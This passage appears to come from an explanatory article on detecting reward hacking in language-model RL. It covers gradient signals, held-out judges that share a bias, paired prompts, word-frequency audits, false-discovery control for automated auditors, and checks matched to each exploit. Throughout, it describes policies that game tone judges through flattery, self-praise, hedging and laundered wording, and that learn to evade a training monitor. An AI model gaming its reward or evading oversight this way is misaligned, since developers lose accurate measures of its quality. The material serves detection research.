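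The agent was better at identifying when the exploit began than what it was. In the tone run, it described the problem as padding with commentary about the answer, but the planted feature was a polite or reassuring closing. A developer who acted on that description might fix the wrong part of the reward.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that policies can learn to evade a monitor used in training.

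### A warning sign in the gradient

When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems without a penalty, the size of the gradient rose as the model began to exploit its judge. Monitoring the gradient takes little extra computation because training already calculates it, and it doesn't require guessing what the exploit is.

A rise in the gradient doesn't always mean trouble, though. In the experiments on summaries, the gradient also spiked each time the researchers reset the KL penalty, then fell as the reward levelled off. The reward model was less accurate during the spikes, as the theory predicts, but training recovered and produced a better summariser.

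A small gradient can also be misleading. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it would not reveal a problem if the policy settled on a reward peak that was flat but wrong. Groups of bland answers that all receive the same score also add nothing to GRPO's gradient, so a policy could look stable when it had exploited a tone judge most completely.

### Held-out judges and shared bias

After training, the simplest check is to score the model with a held-out judge, one that never supplied the reward. If the model's score rises sharply under the training judge but not under the held-out judge, the model has probably learned something specific to the training judge. Agreement between the two judges is harder to interpret.

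Suppose the training judge overrates flattering answers by 0.5 points and the held-out judge overrates them by 0.4. If training raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 90% and changes nothing else, the training score rises by 0.40 and the held-out score by 0.32. None of this gain is real, but a developer might conclude from the held-out score that four fifths of it is.

Something like this may have happened in CHERRL. The table shows the models that Wang and colleagues trained on instruction-following tasks. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark in which another language model compares answers.

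| Training | Instruction benchmark | Arena-Hard | Writing benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The model trained with the self-praise bias did worst on its own task but best on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may give higher scores to the same patterns as the biased reward. They didn't test this, and the result could also be because Arena-Hard measures different skills or because the small differences are noise. The format bias did lower the Arena-Hard score, and all three biased models scored lower on the writing benchmark than the cleanly trained one.

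*Checking the Checkers* describes a clearer case, an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring produced answers that also fooled the gold judge, the researchers' measure of true quality. The resulting model won 89.6% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard.

A held-out judge from another company may not solve the problem, since judges from different companies can all overrate flattery. A developer can test the held-out judge on the same counterfactual pairs and rely on it only for features that it does not overrate.

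### Paired prompts need a measure of noise

Paired prompts can test for uniform neutrality as well as for equal treatment of the left and the right. A model should answer "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" more firmly than "Should the state ban smoking in parks?" If training has narrowed the difference in firmness, the model may have learned to be neutral about everything.

But two answers can differ by chance. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit and asked who was at fault, then repeated the question with reworded versions of each story. When the story was unchanged, the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which could be due to chance. Retelling the story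 from another point of view altered 24.3%, well above the rate for unchanged stories.

The format of the question made an even larger difference. Changes such as asking for the explanation before the verdict, or moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt, reduced agreement to 67.6%. A developer comparing a model before and after tone training should therefore keep the format fixed and ask each question several times. Otherwise, a change in the test could look like an effect of the reward.

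### Reading answers and counting words

A person reading the answers can notice a habit that nobody has thought to measure, such as stories that keep ending at a wedding. If a habit appears in 2% of answers, a reader has to read about 150 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One example may not look like a pattern, so the reader usually has to read more than that.

Readers should see answers from the beginning, middle and end of training in random order, without knowing which stage each came from. Wang and colleagues did this in an audit of their planted features. Five of them labelled 120 answers as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one, and at least four of the five agreed on 84% of the answers. However, all five had worked on the project and already knew which feature to look for, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders would discover it unaided.

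Once someone suspects a habit, a program can count it across far more answers than people could read. To measure how confident a model sounds, van Nuenen and Sachdeva count words such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtract the count of words such as "perhaps" and "seems", and divide by length:

net stance = 100 × (confidence words − uncertainty words) / total words

A 200-word answer with one "clearly" and five hedges scores −2. A developer could compare this average before and after training, but should also look at the two counts separately, because an answer with four confident words and four hedges has a net stance of 0, the same as an answer with neither.

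Counting single words is most useful for finding verbal tics. OpenAI tracked "goblin" this way, but only after a researcher had noticed the word. A program could instead compare the frequency of every word before and after training. It would need a large sample, because in 1,000 answers, a rise from one answer containing a word to three could easily be chance. Testing thousands of words at once would also produce some false alarms.

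### Testing many suspicions at once

The null hypothesis is the assumption that a suspected effect is absent. A test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about one time in 20. An automated auditor that tests for 100 behaviours the model lacks will therefore report about five of them. If the auditor also tests for 20 behaviours the model does have, and detects 16, it will report about 21 in total, of which about 24% are false. The false discovery rate is the average of this percentage over many such audits.

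*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the false discovery rates of auditors built from language models. The auditors questioned another model and reported patterns in its behaviour, and the researchers retested each pattern with 100 new queries. Averaged over several tasks, the rates ranged from roughly 40% to 95%.

In November 2026, the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, published a method called DISCO that keeps the rate below a chosen limit. After each batch of queries about a suspicion, it converts the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the behaviour were absent) into a score:

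e = κ · p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The method multiplies the scores from successive batches, so two results of 0.01 give 25. If the behaviour is absent, the expected score is at most 1, which makes a high score strong evidence that it is present.

The auditor then ranks its suspicions by score. In simplified form, it can report the top k if the lowest score among them is at least

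(number of suspicions tested) / (k × allowed false discovery rate)

Suppose the auditor has tested 20 suspicions with a limit of 10%, and the four highest scores are 90, 80, 70 and 12. Reporting one behaviour requires a score of 200, and reporting two requires both to reach 100, so the auditor can do neither. Reporting three requires each to reach 67, and the top three do. Reporting four would require each to reach 50, but the fourth scores only 12, so the auditor reports three.

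Older versions of this procedure fix the number of tests in advance, while DISCO uses the number actually run. If the auditor had planned to test 30 suspicions but tested only 20, an older version would require scores of 100 to report three of them, and the auditor would report nothing. To keep the guarantee valid, DISCO's standard version shows the auditor only which broad band each score is in, not what the model wrote, when the auditor chooses the next suspicion. The guarantee can also fail, with a probability of about 3% on average in these experiments.

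In one test task related to tone, the auditor, a Gemini model, had to find the circumstances in which GPT-4o-mini answers without hedging words.

| Auditing method | Patterns reported | Confirmed on retest | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to describe itself | 7.50 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Adapts its questions and keeps a log | 7.50 | 6.20 | 14% |
| The same, with an older false-discovery control | 6.15 | 6.15 | 0% |
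| DISCO | 11.97 | 11.69 | 1% |

*Averages per audit. The estimated rate allows for absent patterns that pass the retest by chance.*

Asking the model about its own habits was nearly useless here. With the control, the adaptive auditor lost almost none of its true discoveries, although the average loss across all tasks and auditors was 36%. DISCO confirmed the most patterns of the four, but a simpler rule without its guarantee did about as well on this task.

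A confirmed pattern may not be a fault, and the reward may not have caused it. For example, it may be appropriate for GPT-4o-mini to drop its hedges when a user asks for the capital of France. To look for the effects of a tone judge, an auditor would have to test whether each pattern is more common after training than before. Madras and colleagues didn't do this, though their auditor includes tests for comparing two groups. They also caution that a pattern found with one way of generating prompts may not appear with another.

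### Matching the measure to the exploit

| Exploit | Measure | Sign of exploitation | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform neutrality | Information content, such as specific claims per answer | Fewer claims as the balance score rises | Long, factual answers that avoid any conclusion |
| Hedging inflation | Accuracy at each level of stated confidence | Hedged and plain answers become equally accurate | Hedging on questions with no agreed answer |
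| Stylistic laundering | Content-matched rewrites | The score rises although the objectionable claims remain | Slant in emphasis or in what the answer leaves out |
| Verbal tics | Word frequencies before and after training | A word spreads to unrelated prompts | A habit that appears in many different wordings |

A response can avoid giving a verdict and still contain many facts, so a measure of information content needs a second check alongside it, such as how often the model gives the settled answer when a question has one.

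Accuracy at each confidence level can reveal a change that a hedge count can't interpret. Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions before and after training, with these invented results:

| | Plain answers | Share correct | Hedged answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 700 | 90% | 300 | 50% |
| After training | 200 | 78% | 800 | 78% |

The model answers 780 questions correctly both before and after training, so its overall accuracy is unchanged. Before training, hedged answers were as likely to be wrong as right, but afterwards a hedge gives the reader no information about whether the answer is correct. The increase in hedging might have been an improvement if the added hedges had gone to the answers most likely to be wrong.

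To detect laundering, a developer can rewrite the trained model's answers in the starting model's tone while keeping every claim. If the score drops back to its level before training, the gain came from the wording.
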